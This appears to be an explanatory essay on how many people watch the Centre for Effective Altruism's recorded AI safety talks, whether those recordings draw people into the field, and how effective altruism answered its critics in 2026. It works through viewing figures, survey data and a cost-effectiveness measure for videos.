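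MacAskill and Moorhouse closed the London conference in June 2025 by addressing how effective altruism relates to AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), which MacAskill published that October, gives his own answer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. He wrote that some people now see effective altruism as a legacy movement that will fade as AI safety grows, while others want it to return to global health and animal welfare. He argued for a "third way", with the movement trying to make the whole transition to a society with AGI go well. This work would include the welfare and character of AI systems, their power to persuade people, the concentration of human power, and the governance of space.

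Davidson's and Sebo's subjects are both on that list. MacAskill had explained the reasoning behind it in an 80,000 Hours interview about what he calls "AGI preparedness". He looks for problems that few people work on but that might be about as important as an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic.

A problem can be neglected because there is little anyone can do about it yet, and someone who works on space governance now may be in the same position as Garfinkel's Englishman in 1780. Researchers such as Hubinger also think the older problem of technical safety is far from solved, so moving people away from it would mean losing useful work. How much is lost depends on who moves. A philosopher who takes up AI welfare would probably not have worked on interpretability otherwise, but an experienced machine learning researcher might have.

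## Who watches, and do the recordings bring people into AI safety?

YouTube shows each video's current view total, but dated counts for CEA's AI talks are hard to find, and CEA's reports on 2025 contain none, so it is unclear which AI talk has the largest audience. The channel had about 11,800 subscribers in March 2026, which is small even compared with other channels that cover AI safety. *How to Improve EA's Presence on YouTube* counts at least nineteen AI safety channels with more than 10,000 subscribers, nine of them with more than 100,000.

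The essay also reports what YouTube searches return. The top three results for "AI extinction risk" had over ten million views each, so a newcomer is unlikely to start with a filmed lecture. A search for "wild animal suffering" mostly returned lectures from effective altruism conferences. AI governance may be more like wild animal suffering, since the essay ranks it among the most neglected topics on YouTube. Davidson's talk on coups probably competes with fewer videos than an introduction to extinction risk would, although a topic can also have few videos because few people search for it.

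CEA published some viewing figures in 2020, when the pandemic moved its conferences online. According to its *Mid-year update (2020)*, the YouTube stream of that March's EA Global peaked at 325 simultaneous views, and an online EAGx in June peaked at 434. The June event had 1,424 attendees, and people watched over 3,000 hours of its sessions, or about two hours per attendee. These viewers had set aside a weekend for the event, so the figures are a poor guide to how many strangers come across a recording years later. For 2019, *CEA's 2019 Annual Review* reports only that "tens of thousands" of people a month read or watched CEA's content other than its newsletter, a figure that combines videos and articles.

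YouTube's counts also leave out anyone who listens to the talks on Bergman's podcast.

### Is a small audience enough?

When CEA announced its 2023 recordings, a reader suggested filming the remaining sessions on phones. An organiser doubted that many people would watch.

The reader replied with a rough estimate. Filming and uploading a one-hour session might take someone 90 minutes. If each person who watches at least 20 minutes of it gets a benefit worth 20% of those 90 minutes, or 18 minutes, then five such viewers would together gain as much time as the recording took.

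The weakest assumption is the 20% benefit, which makes 20 minutes of watching worth 18 minutes of a helper's work. Someone who would otherwise have watched another good talk gains much less. If the benefit is only 5%, the recording needs 20 viewers to justify the work. Organisers also have to review footage and get speakers' permission, and if that doubles the work to three hours, the recording needs 40 viewers. Many people who click on a video soon leave. If one in four stays for 20 minutes, getting 40 viewers takes 160 views.

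That is still a modest number, so the case for simple volunteer recordings holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. The reader also left out some benefits, such as letting attendees skip a talk for a meeting and helping speakers improve. The calculation doesn't show that professional filming is worthwhile, because it takes far more resources than 90 minutes of a volunteer's time.

The sum also treats every viewer alike. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to allow for differences between audiences in 2025, when they compared the cost-effectiveness of AI safety channels. Their measure was

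quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

The first three terms give viewer minutes, each of which is one person watching for one minute. Audience quality is 1 for a randomly chosen person and higher for someone who has more influence or is at a turning point in their career. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known maker of AI safety videos. Alignment of message, which is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems, runs from −1 to 1 depending on how closely the message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear.

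An invented example shows how a small expert audience can score well.

| | Conference talk | Popular explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Length | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Share watched | 20% | 40% |
| Viewer minutes | 9,000 | 120,000 |
| Audience quality | 20 | 2 |
| Fidelity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Alignment of message | 1 | 1 |
| Quality-adjusted viewer minutes | 144,000 | 120,000 |

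The talk scores higher with one-thirtieth of the views, mainly because its audience quality is rated 20. If that rating were 5, its score would fall to 36,000. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good AI safety channels produce 150–300 adjusted minutes per dollar. At 150, the talk would justify spending $960 with a rating of 20, but only $240 with a rating of 5. CEA hasn't published the audience data needed to choose between those ratings. The viewers of a technical talk could be machine learning researchers, curious students or attendees catching up on a session they missed.

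Even the seemingly objective figures are uncertain. Abramovitch and Chen assumed by default that people watch about a third of a video. One video maker on their list replied that people watched, on average, only 12% of his most popular podcasts. Long conference talks may be more like podcasts than ten-minute explainers. When the video maker entered his own viewing and cost figures, his score for short clips rose from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389, though Abramovitch disputed the costs.

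The same video maker objected that people who watch a video may not act on it. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video on a quick way to email politicians about the risks of AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. He believed that a polished animation made with the same campaign group had produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. He proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who take the requested action.

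Another critic suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters much less than the first. If so, an hour of viewing is worth less on a channel whose viewers have already heard a lot about AI safety, which may be true of CEA's viewers.

Counting the actions viewers take would favour videos that encourage easy ones. Sending an email takes seconds, while a career change can take years and have many causes. A lecture on singular learning theory doesn't obviously call for any action. Its main use may be to inform people already in or near the field, which the count wouldn't capture.

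### From watching to working

The best-known figure on recruitment comes from the EA Survey 2024, run by Rethink Priorities. According to *How to Improve EA's Presence on YouTube*, podcasts, TED talks and videos together make up less than 12% of the ways respondents first heard of effective altruism. The survey's own breakdowns are consistent with this. Videos other than TED talks were the first source for 2% of men and 0.4% of women, and TED talks for 3.3% of highly engaged respondents and 1.8% of the others. Podcasts account for most of the 12%, and about half of the respondents who named podcasts had heard of the movement on Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. CEA's recordings fall in the small category of non-TED videos, along with everything else on YouTube, so they probably introduced very few respondents to the movement. By comparison, personal contacts were the first source for 17.9% of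 respondents, and 80,000 Hours for 15.8%.

But most conference talks are for people who have already heard of effective altruism, so they might do more to change which problem those people work on. Earlier Rethink Priorities research suggested that about 60% of longtermists, who give priority to the long-run future, had previously favoured a different cause. Someone who joined because of malaria nets and later moved into AI safety after watching a talk by Christiano would not be counted in the survey's 12%.

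The survey also asked what had most helped people to have an impact in the past year. Of those who chose at least one option, 22.9% chose EA Global or EAGx, rising to 35.7% among highly engaged respondents. The published results don't separate people who attended from people who watched the talks later, or those in AI safety from everyone else. No survey of AI safety workers seems to separate attendees from viewers either.

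CEA's career stories are about attending its conferences. In *10 years of EA Global*, Angelina Li recalls volunteering at the 2017 Boston conference, where Amy Labenz noted her name. Five years later, Labenz asked her to consider joining the events team. Attendees since 2018 have reported over 155,000 "meaningful connections", or between eight and nine per attendance. They also rated the conferences as five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time. These are the opinions of people who chose to go, but much of what they valued is missing from a recording.

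The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that attendees made an average of 4.4 new connections at the online EA Global of March 2020, compared with 9.6 at the previous London conference. After the online EAGx in June, half of those who answered its survey said they had made a minor change to their plans, and over a third said they had changed their minds about something. The talks may have contributed to these changes, but so may the 2,495 one-to-one meetings that attendees held, which people who watch the recordings on YouTube don't have.

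A commenter on CEA's anniversary post knew nobody on arriving at the Melbourne conference in 2015. They found one talk there mind-bending, and it made the difficulty of improving the world sink in. Several people in the conference photo later became their colleagues and close friends. A recording of the talk might have changed their thinking in the same way, but it would not have introduced them to those people.

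Video can bring people into AI safety work. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in the field because of Robert Miles's videos. A commenter on *How to Improve EA's Presence on YouTube* traced their interest in effective altruism to a video by Alex O'Connor, whom they already followed. A survey of British teenagers, discussed in *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*, found YouTube and TED talks more important than its author had expected, though a reader thought the results were not very different from the EA Survey's. Miles and O'Connor make videos for the general public, so their success is only weak evidence that filmed lectures have the same effect.

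Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, has chosen that more public style. *The first video from Giving What We Can's new channel is out* says the videos are meant to be an "entry-point" that members can share with friends outside the movement. The team keeps testing titles and thumbnails so that YouTube will recommend the videos. CEA usually labels its recordings with the talk's title and the speaker's name, which helps people looking for that speaker but gives strangers less reason to click.

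### What CEA counts

CEA's engagement funnel is its count of people at successive tiers of involvement, from hearing of effective altruism to working in a high-impact job. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported growth of 20–25% in each of the four tiers CEA measured in 2025. The "Exploring EA" tier grew from 47,000 people to 58,000. It includes anyone who views at least three pages of CEA's main website, clicks a link in its newsletter, logs in to the Forum or attends certain events. The published tables have no row for people who watch CEA's videos.

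The number of people who attended at least one EA Global rose from 2,294 in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025. CEA puts them in a tier called "Committing to Impact" because its admissions standard for the conference resembles its definition of that tier. Many had therefore taken their main steps into the movement before they arrived, so the rise in attendance does not measure growth in new recruits.

The next tier consists of people with a high-impact job who have used CEA's programmes in the previous three years. CEA identifies the jobs from public LinkedIn profiles. This tier grew from about 2,250 people to about 2,700, though the second figure is partly estimated because CEA lost access to the data in November. Around 30% of the growth came from people who already had such a job and were new to CEA's programmes. The rest, perhaps 315 people, used the programmes before finding such a job.

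Li and colleagues say they are not claiming that CEA caused these career changes, since other organisations also help people find such jobs. They have not measured how outcomes would have differed without CEA. The figures also cover every cause area, so they don't show how many of the jobs are in AI safety.

The job figures also don't measure how many people the recordings bring into AI safety. They would exclude someone who watched thirty talks on YouTube, used nothing else of CEA's and then joined an AI lab's safety team, but could include someone who clicked one newsletter link and never watched a talk.

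CEA has asked more directly about the effects of its Forum. In 2020 it drew on surveys and interviews with about 200 users, and at least 13 said the Forum had led them to apply for a new job or research position, according to *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (2020). At least three of them were hired. The answers were self-reported and the most active users were overrepresented, but a similar survey of the channel's viewers would at least produce some cases to examine.

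A shortage of staff may be one reason CEA hasn't done this. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, and its chief of staff wrote that the communications team began 2025 with one full-time member, aimed for seven and ended the year with three (Zach and Oscar, 2026). They reported 15% growth in social media followers but gave no separate figure for YouTube. CEA hired Rory Fenton in January 2026 to improve how it evaluates its work, and he has said measuring career changes and donations is a top priority.

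### The movement's critics in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, CEA had a new reason to care about what outsiders see. After a series of public warnings about AI, commentators and members of the Trump administration attacked effective altruism. The New York Post called it a "wacky cult", and David Sacks described groups linked to it as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher AI regulation. A White House memo accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, collects these attacks.

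Robinson told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and that the movement should explain them better. He saw the attention as a chance to open up, because people had become curious. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who leads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if its story sometimes went untold as a result.

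The channel suits a movement without a spokesperson, since a visitor can hear many people disagree. Leung wanted companies to lead on AI governance, Davidson worries about what powerful companies and governments might do, and Garfinkel told a room of committed members that their arguments for working on AI were too weak. Publishing that last talk is some evidence that the movement isn't a cult. A critic could answer that Garfinkel still ended up favouring work on AI, and that CEA chose who could attend.

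The talks are less effective at persuading hostile strangers. The 2022 panel on aquatic animals could give someone who had heard the White House's joke a serious explanation of why people work on shrimp welfare, but it could also give them more to mock. The speakers were addressing people who already accepted that the suffering of small animals might matter, so they had less need to explain the basics.

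Robinson also said it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", although AI safety currently gets the most emphasis. He pointed out that global health and development has received much more money for many years. Someone browsing the channel cannot see where the money goes, and may judge the movement by the talks YouTube recommends.

Abi Olvera, a former diplomat, made a related defence in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026). She wrote that people who think AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone are a loud minority, and that most AI safety work is on narrower problems such as cybersecurity and export controls. Her evidence comes mostly from people she knows. She also suspects that some of the loudest people privately think the risk is lower than they say, and sound more certain than they are to make others act. If she is right, the critics have a fair complaint about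 those people, though not about the movement as a whole.

She herself came to effective altruism through a book, and some months after reading it she flew from a posting in West Africa to the 2017 conference in California. Olvera writes that AI safety now has its own training programmes, such as BlueDot's, and that many people join because they care about AI rather than because of effective altruism. These people may never need to visit CEA's channel. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference in October, came to the subject through effective altruism. He told AFP that he had found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" at first and had been "totally wrong" about it. AFP didn't report what changed his mind.
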